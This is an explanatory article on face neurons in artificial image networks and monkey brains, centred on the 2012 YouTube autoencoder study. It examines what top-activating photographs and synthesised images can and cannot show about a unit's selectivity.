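# Face neurons in image networks: top-activating photographs and synthesised images

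## What is a face neuron, and in what two ways is it pictured?

A face neuron is a cell in a brain, or a single computed value in an artificial neural network, that responds more strongly to faces than to other objects. The term comes from neuroscience, where it refers to cells in the temporal lobe of monkeys. Computer scientists borrowed the idea for networks that process images, and they usually illustrate such a neuron with two pictures side by side. One is a sheet of the real photographs from a large collection that gave the neuron its highest output. The other is an image that a computer produced by adjusting pixels, step by step, to raise the neuron's output as far as possible. Whether two face-like pictures show that the neuron is a face detector depends on how each picture was made and on what "detector" means.

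### Units, receptive fields and channels

An image enters a network as a long list of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel in each colour. The network passes these numbers through a series of layers, each of which consists of units. A unit does a small sum. It multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and puts the total through a simple fixed function, often one that replaces negative totals with zero:

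a = φ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Here the x's are the inputs, the w's the weights, b the constant, φ the fixed function and a the unit's activation. Units in the first layer take pixels as inputs, units in the second layer take the activations of the first, and so on up to the network's output. Papers use "neuron" and "unit" interchangeably. A unit is called a face neuron only after somebody compares its activations across many images and notices that the images with high activations show faces.

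Many units connect to only a small part of the layer below. The part of the image that can affect a unit's activation is called its receptive field, a term from the physiology of vision. *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* (Le, Ranzato and colleagues, 2012) describes the network that contains the best-known artificial face neuron. In that network, a first-layer unit connects to a patch of 18 by 18 pixels in an image of 200 by 200. A unit higher up combines many such patches, so its receptive field is larger. A unit whose receptive field covers only an eye cannot respond to the arrangement of eyes, nose and mouth, even if the photographs that activate it most look like faces.

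Convolutional networks, the most common kind for images, apply the same set of weights, called a filter, at every position in the image. All the units that share a filter form a channel. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article by Olah and colleagues on how to picture the inside of such networks, writes layerₙ[x, y, z] for the unit at position (x, y) in channel z of layer n, and layerₙ[:, :, z] for the whole channel. Researchers often call either one a "neuron". Most of the images in that article target a whole channel, though its text mainly uses the word "neuron". A channel has one activation for each position in a photograph, so to rank photographs by channel, researchers must first reduce these activations to one number, such as the largest or the average. The 2012 network doesn't require this step, because Le and colleagues gave each position its own weights and their face neuron is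 a single unit.

### Training and the gradient

The weights begin as random numbers, and training changes them. In training with labels, people have labelled each photograph with the name of what it shows. The network computes a score for every name on the list, and the training program alters the weights so that the right name scores higher. These labels apply to the network's output and do not assign a role to any particular unit in the layers between input and output. Training without labels needs a goal that the images themselves can supply. An autoencoder, the type of network that Le and colleagues used, turns an image into activations and then reconstructs the image from them. The error is the difference between the original and the reconstruction. Le and colleagues wanted to find out whether a unit selective for faces could arise when nobody had marked any image as containing one.

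To improve the weights, the program needs to know, for each weight, how fast the error would rise or fall if that weight rose slightly. The list of these rates is the gradient, and backpropagation is the standard way to compute it. The program starts at the output and works back through the layers, multiplying rates of change along the way using the chain rule of calculus.

A network with two pixels and two units can show this. The first unit computes h = 2x₁ − x₂ (or zero, if that is negative), and the second computes a = 3h. With x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.2, h is 0.8 and a is 2.4. Suppose we want to know how fast a changes with the first unit's weight on x₁, which is currently 2. Going backwards, a changes three times as fast as h, and h changes 0.5 times as fast as that weight, so the rate is 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. For the pixel x₁, the first step is the same factor of 3, but h changes twice as fast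 as x₁, so the rate is 3 × 2 = 6. For x₂ it is 3 × (−1) = −3. Brightening the first pixel by 0.01 would therefore raise a by 0.06, and brightening the second by the same amount would lower it by 0.03.

The calculation used to train a network can also, with almost no change, give the rate at which a neuron's activation changes with each pixel. Training adjusts the weights while the image stays fixed. Afterwards, a researcher can hold the weights fixed and calculate how the image would have to change to activate the neuron more strongly.

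*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), by Simonyan and colleagues, explains what these pixel rates mean by starting from the simplest model. If a score is just a weighted sum of pixels, the size of each weight is the importance of its pixel, and this holds for every image. A deep network is not a weighted sum. Close to one particular image I₀, though, a weighted sum approximates it:

S(I) ≈ w · I + b, where w is the derivative of S with respect to I, taken at I₀

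The weights w now apply to I₀ and images close to it, and a different photograph has different weights. They can be used to make a saliency map, which *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes as a picture that is brightest at the pixels where a small change would most alter the network's prediction. A saliency map describes an existing photograph. To use the same gradient to make a new image, the computer has to change the pixels slightly, recompute the gradient at the changed image, and repeat.

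### Face cells, hand cells and grandmothers

In the late 1960s, Charles Gross and his colleagues recorded from single cells in monkeys' inferior temporal cortex, a region low on the side of the brain that takes part in visual learning. *Visual Properties of Neurons in Inferotemporal Cortex of the Macaque* (Gross, Rocha-Miranda and Bender, 1972) describes one cell that did not respond to any of their light stimuli but fired vigorously when they waved a hand at the screen. They spent the next twelve hours testing it with paper cutouts. The cell responded more strongly the more a cutout looked, to the experimenters, like the shadow of a monkey's hand, and no simple physical measure explained the ranking. The paper mentions faces only in passing. For at least three cells, complex coloured patterns such as photographs of faces or trees worked better than the standard bars of light, but the team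 never determined which features mattered. Gross resisted the names "face cell" and "hand cell", according to Discover (2009).

Desimone, Albright and colleagues reported a systematic search in *Stimulus-Selective Properties of Inferior Temporal Neurons in the Macaque* (1984). They tested 151 cells with bars, edges and a standard set of fourteen objects, including a plastic head, a hand, an apple, a snake, a spider and several brushes. Only three cells responded best to faces, and two to hands. They then tested 50 cells in a small zone deep in a fold of the temporal lobe, where others had already reported face-responsive cells. Of these, 17 responded strongly to the model face and weakly or not at all to anything else in the set.

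Desimone and colleagues then tested these twenty face cells in a way that is still a good model of how to question a label. They showed each cell a variety of human and monkey faces, and it responded to all of them. In one typical cell, removing the eyes, the snout or the colour cut the response by about 40 per cent, and no single part alone produced as strong a response as the whole face. Rearranging the features almost eliminated the response, even though many of the lines and edges were still there. Many of the cells also had a preferred view, some the front of the head and some the profile. General excitement could not explain the results, since snakes and spiders upset the monkeys in their home cages but did not activate these cells. They concluded that the list of what a cell required "approached a general description of a face". This careful wording leaves open the possibility that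 some simpler description might fit.

By then, a more extreme idea was circulating, that of a "grandmother cell", a hypothetical neuron that responds only to one specific, meaningful thing, such as your grandmother. *Genealogy of the “Grandmother Cell”* (Gross, 2002) traces the name to a tall tale that Jerry Lettvin told his students at MIT around 1969, in which a surgeon removes every cell in a patient's brain that responds to the patient's mother, then starts studying grandmothers. The Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski had seriously proposed much the same idea in 1967, and had predicted cells for faces and hands. The rival view is that a pattern of activity across many cells represents your grandmother, with each cell responding somewhat differently and none responding only to her.

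Face cells were for some time the best evidence for the grandmother idea, but Gross thought most of them did not meet its strict criteria. Even the most selective ones usually respond to a variety of individual faces, though more weakly. They also differ in which aspects of a face affect them, which suggested to him that they work as a group.

Cells in the human brain came closer. Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues recorded from eight epilepsy patients who had electrodes implanted for medical reasons (*Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, 2005). One cell fired to all seven photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston on her own and hardly at all to the other pictures in a set of 87. It did not fire to photographs of her with Brad Pitt. Another cell fired to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, including some of her in costume as Catwoman, to a drawing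 of her, and to her written name, which have no visual feature in common.

Even so, Quian Quiroga and colleagues did not claim that each cell responds to only one person. Some cells responded to more than one individual or object, and a recording session of about half an hour leaves time to show only a tiny share of possible pictures. Also, if each cell responded to just one of all the things a person knows, a set of about ninety pictures would be unlikely to include it. The researchers quickly found pictures that triggered responses, which suggests that each cell responds to several things.

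Le and colleagues cite both the monkey and the human recordings, and present their network as a test of whether the specificity of a "grandmother neuron" could be learned from unlabelled images alone. They were looking for a unit that responds to faces in general, though, and not to one person. The working definition in neuroscience is looser still. *Face neurons encode nonsemantic features* (Bardon, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) defines a face neuron as one that responds more strongly to faces than to other objects, so such a neuron may also respond to many other things.

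### The photographs and the synthesised image

To get the top-activating photographs, a researcher fixes the network's weights, runs every image in a collection through it, records the unit's activation for each one and shows the images with the highest activations. The results depend on the collection, as they did for Desimone's team with their fourteen objects. If something outside the collection would activate the unit more strongly, this method won't reveal it, and a collection full of portraits will tend to produce portraits. The method's advantage is that every picture shown is a real input with a measured activation.

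The synthesised image is the result of a search with no collection behind it. Which input of any kind would activate the unit most? If f(x) is the unit's activation for an image x, the photographs are the members of a given set with the largest f(x), while the synthesised image is an attempt at

x* = arg max f(x)

over all possible arrangements of pixels, within some limit on their values. There are far too many to try, so the computer typically starts from random noise and follows the gradient uphill, usually with some added pressure towards natural-looking images. Gross and his colleagues were doing something similar by hand in their twelve hours with scissors and paper, and Bardon's group has since automated the search for cells in living monkeys. In a network the search is much easier, because backpropagation supplies the direction of every step. It still gives only the best image found,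 which need not be the best there is, and nothing guarantees that it resembles anything a camera could record.

### Four claims to keep apart

A reader who sees rows of faces next to a ghostly synthetic one may come away believing any of the following:

1. The unit responds to faces. This should hold for faces in general, including ordinary ones that never make it to the top of the list.
2. The unit responds only to faces. Here the evidence has to come from everything that is not a face, and above all from things that resemble one in some respect.
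3. The unit learned this from the data. If so, the selectivity should depend on what the training images contained, and it should be weaker or absent in a network that has not been trained or has hardly met a face.
4. The network uses the unit. A unit can respond to faces while the later layers make little of its activation, so the test is to interfere with the unit, for example by switching it off, and measure what the network then does worse.

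## How was the 2012 face neuron found, and what did its pictures show?

Le and colleagues built a network with about a billion weights, when other large networks had around ten million. They trained it on unlabelled images for three days on a cluster of 1,000 machines, then searched its neurons for one that could separate faces from everything else. The best neuron classified about four in five test images correctly.

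### A billion weights and no labels

The training set held one colour frame from each of 10 million YouTube videos. The team ran a standard face detector on 100,000 patches cut at random from these frames, and it detected faces in fewer than 3 per cent of the patches.

The network has three stages, each with the same three layers. Units in the first layer, the filtering layer, compute weighted sums over a small patch of their input. Each unit in the second layer pools a 5-by-5 neighbourhood of those sums by taking the square root of the sum of their squares (L2 pooling). A pooling unit therefore has a high activation whenever any of its filters matches the image strongly, which makes it less sensitive to small shifts and distortions. The third layer normalises contrast. It subtracts from each unit a weighted average of its neighbours and divides the result by the neighbours' overall strength,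 so that faint and strong patterns produce similar activations.

Training adjusted only the filtering layers. It minimised this quantity:

Σᵢ ( ‖W₂W₁ᵀx⁽ⁱ⁾ − x⁽ⁱ⁾‖² + λ Σⱼ √(ε + Hⱼ(W₁ᵀx⁽ⁱ⁾)²) )

Here x⁽ⁱ⁾ is the i-th training example, and W₁ᵀx⁽ⁱ⁾ is the list of filter outputs for it. The matrix W₂ turns those outputs back into an image, so the first term is the squared reconstruction error, which is small only if the filter outputs preserve the information in the example. The second term adds up the activations of the pooling units. Hⱼ holds the fixed, equal weights that pooling unit j uses to combine the squared filter outputs, ε is a small constant, and λ, which the team set to 0.1, sets the weight of the second term relative to the first. Keeping the sum low means that few pooling units are strongly active for any one image, which is what "sparse" means in a sparse autoencoder.

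The square root also makes filters in the same pooling unit tend to respond to the same images. Suppose an image produces an output of 1 from each of four filters and 0 from the rest, and ignore ε. If the four filters belong to one pooling unit, the penalty is √(1 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 2. If they belong to four different pooling units, it is 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4. The pools never change, so training lowers the penalty by changing the filters. The formula does not refer to faces or any other objects. The team added up the quantity for all three stages and trained the stages together.

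### One neuron out of the whole network

The team used labels only after training, to score the neurons. The test set had 37,000 images, of which 13,026 were photographs from Labeled Faces in the Wild, a collection for research on face recognition. The other 23,974 were a random sample from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs of objects. The team resized the images to fit the top neurons' input area, so the score does not measure how well a neuron detects a small face in a large frame.

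For each neuron, the researchers found the lowest and highest activation over the test set and placed 20 equally spaced thresholds in between. At each threshold, they classified an image as "face" if the neuron's activation was above it and "no face" otherwise. A neuron's score was its accuracy at the best threshold. They repeated the procedure for human bodies and cat faces, with the same ratio of positive to negative images.

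| Best neuron or filter | Faces | Human bodies | Cat faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answering "no" | 64.8% | 64.8% | 64.8% |
| Same network, untrained | 67.0% | 66.5% | 66.0% |
| First layer of the trained network | 71.0% | 67.2% | 67.1% |
| Best linear filter | 74.0% | 68.1% | 67.8% |
| Trained without contrast normalisation | 78.5% | 71.8% | 69.3% |
| Full trained network | 81.7% | 76.8% | 74.6% |

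The neuron's accuracy of 81.7 per cent is less impressive than it sounds, because always answering "no face" would be right 64.8 per cent of the time. The neuron made about 6,800 errors, compared with 13,026 for the constant answer. The accuracy figure doesn't show how many of the neuron's errors were missed faces and how many were false alarms. If they were all missed faces, it missed about half the faces in the test. If they were all false alarms, it mistook 28 per cent of the other images for faces. The team's plots of the activations show that faces tend to come out above zero and other images below it, so one threshold separates them only roughly.

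The experiment used the same 37,000 images to choose the neuron, set its threshold and measure its accuracy. This usually inflates a score, because the best of many candidates is partly lucky, but luck can't have added much here. With so many images, chance moves an accuracy of 82 per cent by about 0.2 points either way, and even the luckiest of a million equally good neurons would typically gain only about one point. The untrained network provides a more direct check. It had the same architecture and went through the same selection of neuron and threshold, and it scored 2.2 points higher than always giving the same answer.

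A more serious worry is that the faces and the other images came from different collections, so any regular difference between them, such as framing or background, would help a neuron to score well. The linear-filter baseline gives some idea of how much simple differences could help. The team cut 100,000 random patches from the training images, measured how closely each patch matched every test image (the cosine of the angle between the two lists of pixel values), and kept the best patch with its best threshold. It reached 74.0 per cent accuracy. A single fixed template therefore accounts for more than half of the neuron's advantage over the constant answer, and the trained network adds the remaining 7.7 points.

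Le and colleagues also tested whether the network needed faces in its training data. They used the face detector to remove every training image with a detected face, then trained the network again. The best neuron now scored 72.5 per cent, slightly below the best linear filter. A billion weights and enough video of any kind are therefore not sufficient to produce the same neuron. This is good evidence for the third of the four claims, that the selectivity is linked to the training data. It is less exact about which part of the data mattered, because removing images with faces usually also removed hair, necks and shoulders.

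Scale and data were not enough either. For comparison, the team ran ordinary deep autoencoders and K-means, which sorts images into groups of similar ones, on 1,000 machines for three days, like the main network. The autoencoders reached 72.3 per cent with three layers and 70.9 per cent with six, and K-means reached 72.5 per cent with 30,000 groups.

### The 48 photographs and the computed face

With the neuron in hand, the team used two kinds of picture to check whether its preferred input was a face. One was a sheet of the 48 test images with the highest activations, which leaves out nearly everything behind the 81.7 per cent, errors included. The other was a synthesised image, the solution of

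x* = arg max f(x; W, H), subject to ‖x‖₂ = 1

This is the search for the strongest input again, where W and H are the learned weights, with the added condition that the squares of all the pixel values must add up to 1. The condition stops the search from raising the activation by turning up the contrast, so it can only rearrange light and dark. The team used projected gradient search, which tries different lengths for each step along the gradient and rescales the image after each step so that the squares again add up to 1. Le and colleagues write that they looked for the input that maximises the output, but their printed formula has "arg min", which would find the image that activates the neuron least. This is presumably a slip, since the published result looks like a face.

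The team noted that the top photographs may suffer from fitting to noise, because an image can rank highly through some accident of its pixels. The numerical search can get stuck in a local optimum, an image that no small change improves even though a very different image would activate the neuron more. Since these weaknesses differ, the team treated the methods as complementary, and concluded from the two pictures that "the tested neuron indeed learns the concept of faces".

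The photographs add little to the evidence from the neuron's score. They come from the same 37,000 images the team used to choose this neuron for its high activation to faces, so the top photographs were almost certain to show faces. The synthesised image is better evidence because the search used no photographs and its only constraint was a fixed norm, which didn't push the image towards looking natural. The image's resemblance to a face must therefore come from the network's weights.

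"Concept" is still a stronger word than the evidence supports. Both pictures show inputs that activate the neuron most strongly, and the random ImageNet images were not chosen to resemble faces. The 2012 experiments did not include tests like those of Desimone's team, who rearranged the features of a face and cut parts out before describing what the monkey cells needed in order to respond.

### Shifts, turned heads, cats and bodies

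The team also tested the neuron on altered faces. They shifted and resized ten face images and plotted the neuron's average response to them as the change grew. For turned heads, they used ten sequences from the Sheffield Face Database, each showing one person's head as it rotates. They describe the neuron as robust to all three changes. Rotation is the most interesting, because turning a head changes which features are visible, and many of the monkey cells had a preferred view. But ten faces are few, and the average can stay high even if the response to some of them falls sharply.

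The same search found a neuron for cat faces and one for human bodies. Their scores are in the table above, though the paper's running text gives 74.8 and 76.7 per cent, a trivial difference. Both neurons beat the best linear filter, the body neuron by a wider margin than the face neuron and the cat neuron by a somewhat narrower one. The face result is therefore unlikely to be peculiar to one test collection. The look of a neuron's top-activating photographs, however, depends heavily on the collection. The body neuron's are all black and white, even though the network trained on colour frames, because the team tested it on black-and-white pedestrian images.

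A separate experiment used the learned weights as the starting point for labelled training on ImageNet. The resulting network named the right category out of about 22,000 for 15.8 per cent of images, compared with 13.6 per cent for an identical network that started from random weights and 9.3 per cent for the best earlier method. Learning without labels therefore improved later recognition, though most of the gain over earlier methods came from the rest of the system. We can't tell from this experiment whether the face neuron helped, because labelled training changed all the weights and nobody tested the network with that neuron switched off.

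### Smaller and larger repeats

Coates, Karpathy and Ng (2012), in *Emergence of Object-Selective Features in Unsupervised Feature Learning*, got a result similar to the billion-weight network's from a much simpler system, using 240 processor cores instead of 16,000. They cut 57 million greyscale patches of 32 by 32 pixels from YouTube thumbnails and applied K-means in two rounds. The first round produced small filters, which they grouped by similarity so that a group responds if any of its members does. The second round used the groups' outputs to produce 150,000 larger features.

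They used each feature as a face detector and computed the area under its precision-recall curve, which measures how well it finds faces without raising false alarms. These scores are not comparable with the accuracies in the table. The best feature scored 86 per cent, a linear classifier trained on labelled faces scored 77 per cent, and K-means applied directly to whole patches scored at most 64 per cent. Stacking the layers evidently produced the higher score, which would also explain why K-means did poorly in the 2012 comparison.

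Their patches also address an objection to the original result. People tend to point video cameras at faces, so a network trained on whole frames is trained on many faces of similar size and position. Random patches remove most of that regularity. The authors estimate that far fewer than one patch in a thousand contained a well-framed face, but face-selective features still appeared.

In a closer replication, *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems*, Coates, Huval and colleagues (2013) trained nearly the same three-stage network, with 1.8 billion weights, on 10 million YouTube thumbnails, using three machines with graphics processors. The best face neuron scored 88.2 per cent, against 64.7 per cent for guessing. The best neuron in a random network scored 64.8 per cent, so almost all of the gain over guessing came from training. The best neurons for bodies and cats scored 80.2 and 73.0 per cent.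 Images synthesised by the 2012 procedure looked similar to the earlier ones.

Coates and colleagues then trained a network with 11 billion weights and were surprised to find that its best neurons were less selective, at 86.5 per cent for faces, 74.5 for bodies and 69.4 for cats. Selectivity in single neurons therefore does not simply grow with network size. These two replications are not fully independent of the original, because Andrew Ng is an author of all three papers and Quoc Le, the first author of the 2012 paper, advised on the 2013 one.

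### Can a network have face neurons before it has seen anything?

Le and colleagues took their work to suggest that a baby could in principle learn to group faces together because it has seen many of them, without supervision or reward. *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* (Baek, Song and colleagues, 2021) raised the opposite possibility, that a network can have face neurons before any training.

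They gave AlexNet, a standard convolutional network, random weights and recorded the responses of the 43,264 units in its fifth and last convolutional layer. The images were greyscale pictures of faces, scrambled faces, hands, horns, flowers and chairs, matched for brightness, contrast, size and position. A unit counted as face-selective if its average response to 200 faces was significantly higher than its response to each other category, at a threshold of one in a thousand. Across 100 random networks, they found an average of 250 such units per network, about 0.6 per cent of the layer. That is too many to be chance, because one comparison per unit at this threshold would produce about 43 false positives, and each unit had to pass five.

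The units responded about as weakly to scrambled faces as to other objects, so they were not simply detecting eyes and mouths. The same was true of texture-like versions that keep the fine detail of a face but destroy its layout. The units also responded more strongly to four further sets of faces than to the non-face images. Baek and colleagues then tested the 1,000 categories of ImageNet and found selective units for 39 of them, mostly objects with a simple and distinctive layout. They suggest that faces also have such a layout, for example a few dark patches in regular positions on a lighter background. They measured how tightly each category's images cluster in the layer's activations, rather than layout itself, and found that categories with tighter clusters tended to have more selective units (a correlation of 0.59).

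This seems to contradict the random networks of 2012 and 2013, whose best neurons hardly beat guessing. The difference lies largely in the criterion. Baek and colleagues measure the strength of selectivity by an index:

FSI = (average response to faces − average response to non-faces) / √((σ²_face + σ²_non-face) / 2)

The σ's are standard deviations, so the index is the gap between the averages in units of the typical spread. With 200 images per category, a unit with an index of 0.5 would normally pass the significance test. But if the two sets of activations form bell curves of equal width, the unit's best threshold on the 2012 mix of images would be right about 66 per cent of the time, compared with 64.8 per cent for always answering "no face". Reaching 81.7 per cent would require an index of about 1.7. A network can therefore have hundreds of units that are face-selective by the 2021 definition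 but none that works as a detector by itself. The researchers could detect faces with the untrained AlexNet only after training a separate classifier, with labels, on its units' responses.

Later studies have challenged even this weaker kind of selectivity. Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024), in *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, compared a random AlexNet with one that had learned, without labels, to give distinct outputs for distinct photographs. In one late layer, 35.7 per cent of the trained network's units passed their test for selectivity to faces, bodies, scenes or words. In the random network, 14.6 per cent passed, and their preferences were about half as strong. Only the trained units kept their preferences on a second image set, which was in colour and had more varied objects.

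*Self-supervised learning yields representational signatures of category-selective cortex* (Janini and Cichy, 2026) reports the same result with a different architecture, ResNet-50. In eight networks trained without labels, 3.6 per cent of the units in the last stage preferred faces and still did so in two new image sets. Candidate units from an untrained network and from the early layers of the trained networks lost their preference, which suggests that such units respond to some simple property that happens to separate faces from objects in one particular image set.

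The largest test is a 2026 preprint by Dipani and Ratan Murty, *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity*. None of their 20 untrained networks met a strict criterion across faces, bodies and scenes, while selective units appeared reliably in the trained networks. The strict criterion corresponds to a gap of about 0.6 standard deviations between faces and every other category. With a looser criterion of about 0.25 standard deviations, they found units in the untrained networks, but those units did not consistently show the same preferences on new images.

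The 2021 units may have passed their test on new images because the four extra sets in that study consisted only of faces. A unit that responds more strongly to some simple property of faces than to the particular hands, horns, flowers and chairs in the original set would pass that test, but would fail when the objects were changed too. This explanation is a conjecture, but it fits all four studies. On the present evidence, an untrained network has weak preferences for faces within a given set of images, and training is needed for a preference that holds when the set changes.

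In their 2021 study, Baek and colleagues trained AlexNet on a version of ImageNet without the categories that had recognisable faces. The selectivity index of the face units fell, as the 2012 control would suggest. But it also fell after training on ordinary ImageNet, which contains many faces but no category for them, and rose only when they added faces as a labelled category. These results are hard to reconcile with the work on networks trained without labels, where training on the same ImageNet photographs produces strong face units. The studies differ in layer, training goal and test, and nobody has yet established which difference is responsible.

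The synthesised images from the untrained networks matter most for interpreting a picture of a face neuron. The 2021 team made them in two ways. One used an image generator trained on natural photographs, so the face-like look could have come from the generator. The other used no photographs. It started from random light and dark blobs, added them up in proportion to the unit's response to each, and repeated this 100 times. Both methods produced face-like configurations for the face-selective units, and these activated the units more strongly than real faces did. A network that has never processed a photograph can therefore still yield a synthesised image that looks like a face. The evidence that the 2012 neuron owed its selectivity to the faces in its training data is the drop from 81.7 to 72.5 per cent, since no picture of the neuron could have shown this.

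## What do the photographs that most activate a unit show, and what do they leave out?

To make a sheet of top-activating photographs, a program sorts every image in a collection by the unit's activation and shows only the top of the list. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) describes a current version that ranks 50,000 images for each neuron and keeps the top 20. A heatmap next to each image marks where in the image the neuron was active. An AI model then uses the sheet to classify the neuron as responding to one visual feature or to several unrelated ones.

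When a neuron has many activations per image, the order of the photographs also depends on whether researchers rank them by the largest activation or by the average, as in the 2026 paper. Suppose a channel has 49 positions, and one photograph activates a single position at 10 and the rest at zero. Its largest activation is 10 and its average is about 0.2. A second photograph activates every position at 1, so its largest activation and its average are both 1. The first photograph ranks higher by largest activation but lower by average. Ranking by the average can therefore leave a small face in a wide street scene off the sheet, even though the channel responded to it strongly.

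Researchers also often crop each photograph to the receptive field of the most active position. This is safe in a convolutional network, because nothing outside that region can affect the activation. It is less safe in a vision transformer, a newer type of network that cuts the image into patches and lets every patch exchange information with all the others. In *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) studied directions in a vision transformer, which they found by training a sparse autoencoder on a layer's activations and which they call features. A direction is a weighted combination of the units in a layer, and a single unit is the special case where all the other weights are zero.

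One feature, which researchers named "Despair", was most active at a patch of floor in the background of a photograph. They traced the activation mainly to some spilled pills elsewhere in the picture, which a crop around the most active patch would have left out. They reviewed the first 100 features in each layer by hand and found few such mismatches in the early layers, but about 14 per cent in one late layer. To test the tracing, they added patches of a photograph to a blank image. The activation recovered faster when they started with the patches that had the most traced influence than when they started with the most active ones.

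### Real inputs, and all of them ranked

Ranking photographs shows real inputs and covers the whole collection, so a researcher can look at the middle and bottom of the list as well as the top. *Feature Visualization* describes this as a big advantage over synthesis, which generally gives just one extreme example. Photographs that don't fit the pattern are also useful. Most of the photographs that activated one channel suggested dog fur, but one showed a spoon with a similar colour and texture.

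Le and colleagues argued that their test set was large enough for its top images to reliably include some close to the best possible input. But the mix of images in a test set matters at least as much as its size.

### The same unit with many faces and with few

The following numbers are an illustration, not measurements from the 2012 network. Assume that the unit's activations form a bell curve (a normal distribution) for faces and another for all other images, and that the two curves are equally wide. Measure activation in standard deviations, with the average at 0 for other images and at 1.7 for faces. With 13,026 faces and 23,974 other images, as in the 2012 test, the threshold that makes the fewest errors is

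t = 1.7/2 + ln(23,974/13,026)/1.7 ≈ 1.21

At this threshold the unit misses about 31 per cent of the faces (about 4,060) and wrongly classifies about 11 per cent of the other images (about 2,720) as faces. It classifies 81.7 per cent of all the images correctly, the same as the real neuron.

The top 48 images are those with activations above roughly 4.4. About one face in 270 exceeds that level, which is 2.7 standard deviations above the average for faces. Only about one in 170,000 other images exceeds it, because it is 4.4 standard deviations above their average. On average, 47.9 of the 48 images would be faces, so we should expect a perfect-looking sheet even from a unit that misses nearly a third of all faces.

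We should expect a much worse unit to produce almost the same sheet of photographs. The best neuron trained without detected faces reached 72.5 per cent accuracy. Under the same assumptions, that corresponds to a gap of about 1.0 standard deviation between the averages, and all but two or three of the neuron's top 48 photographs would still be faces.

If the original unit stays the same but only 37 of the 37,000 images in the collection are faces, an image needs an activation of about 3.0 to reach the top 48. On average, those 48 include 3.4 faces and 44.6 other images. Faces are still about 70 times as common in the top 48 as in the collection, which is a strong preference, but a viewer would see a few faces among many other images and probably wouldn't call the unit a face neuron.

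The exact counts mean little, because real activations may not follow bell curves, and the top of a ranking depends on the extreme tails, where that assumption is least reliable. But for any pair of overlapping curves, the photographs on the sheet depend on the collection as well as the unit. A caption that doesn't say how many faces the collection contained therefore omits part of the reason those photographs appear.

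### Things that appear together

A photograph of a face usually also contains hair, a neck, skin tones and a roughly oval outline. If all 48 photographs have all of these, the unit could be responding to any one of them or to several in combination, and more photographs of the same kind won't show which. The researcher needs images that have some of these features without the others, such as the back of a head, but these are unlikely to be at the top of the list if hair alone isn't enough to activate the unit strongly.

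*From Activation to Intervention* (Gu, Beattie and colleagues, 2026) shows that photographs can fail to distinguish two features, using images of closely related categories such as bird species. The two features were active on nearly the same photographs and in nearly the same regions, but one tracked whether a pattern was present and the other how dense it was. The researchers could tell them apart only by changing each feature's activation inside the network and using a separate decoder to turn the altered activations back into a picture.

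*Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) also criticises explanations based on top images for relying on correlated evidence, and its method uses no photographs. The method feeds the network a blank white image, adds the feature's direction to the activations, and has a language model describe the image from the altered activations. Both approaches show the effects of a feature once it is active, but they don't directly measure which photographs would activate it. They can therefore supplement the ranking of photographs but can't replace it.

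### Another collection, another meaning

Changing the collection hid a unit's preference in the calculation above, but it can also suggest a different preference. A clear example comes from BERT, a language model, using sentences instead of photographs. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through the model and looked at the ten in each collection that most activated a given neuron. For neuron 221, three of the lists would each have supported a confident but different label. The top questions from the website Quora asked about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from a set of Wikipedia passages began with a date and reported an event. In the top sentences from a set of novels, characters took something out of a pocket, a coat or a briefcase.

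The team then had two people look for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without telling them whether the sentences were top-ranked or random. Both people found a pattern in 80 per cent of the top-ranked sets and 14 per cent of the random sets, so the patterns were mostly real. But they changed with the collection the sentences came from, and a single neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four collections.

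Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this to the way BERT arranges sentences. Each sentence produces 768 activations, which we can treat as a point in 768-dimensional space. Similar sentences lie close together, and the four collections occupy largely separate regions. Ranking sentences by a neuron's activation picks out the points furthest along one axis. Within any one region, these points are often close neighbours, and so similar sentences, whichever axis is used. A coherent list can therefore result from which sentences lie at the edge of a collection, and these differ between collections.

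In images, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, found a related effect. They took 123 neurons from a network trained to recognise scenes and labelled each one twice, using two collections of photographs in which people had marked the objects. The labelling method came from *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017). It marks the image regions where a unit's activation is in its top 0.5 per cent and compares them with the regions people have marked for each concept:

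IoU = area in both regions / area in either region

The concept with the highest score becomes the unit's label if the score is above 0.04. This threshold is low, since two regions of equal size reach it when they share about 8 per cent of their area.

About half of the 123 neurons received very different labels from the two collections. One was labelled "pool table" using the first collection and "horse" using the second, and another changed from "washing machine" to "bicycle". Ramaswamy and colleagues considered whether such neurons might respond to both things, but the label from one collection usually scored below 0.04 in the other. They suspect that the labels differ because the collections contain different mixes of images. Dogs, for example, appeared in 12.0 per cent of one collection and 0.5 per cent of the other. Many of the conflicting labels also scored only just above the threshold,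 so some of these neurons may never have had a good label. The other half of the neurons kept the same or a similar label, such as "plant" and "potted plant", which is more agreement than the results for BERT would suggest.

### Would any direction do?

If coherent top images can come from the shape of the collection, they should also appear for directions that nobody trained the network to have, and they do. Bolukbasi and colleagues repeated their test with random weighted combinations of BERT's neurons, and both readers found a pattern in 82 per cent of the sets, as often as for real neurons. Researchers had already reported in 2013 that, in image networks, the top images for random combinations of units looked just as meaningful as those for single units. This makes it harder to infer a unit's role from its top photographs, because those for a random direction may look equally convincing.

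Bau and colleagues tested the 2013 claim more strictly. They replaced the 256 channels in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes with 256 random mixtures of those channels, by multiplying the layer's activations by a random rotation matrix. A rotation loses no information, so the network gives exactly the same answers as before if the next layer first reverses it. The mixtures matched 80 per cent fewer labelled concepts than the original channels, though they should have matched about as many if meaningful directions were equally common everywhere. Partial rotations reduced the number by less. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), a longer version of the study, reports a significant drop for two more networks, one trained on scenes and one on objects.

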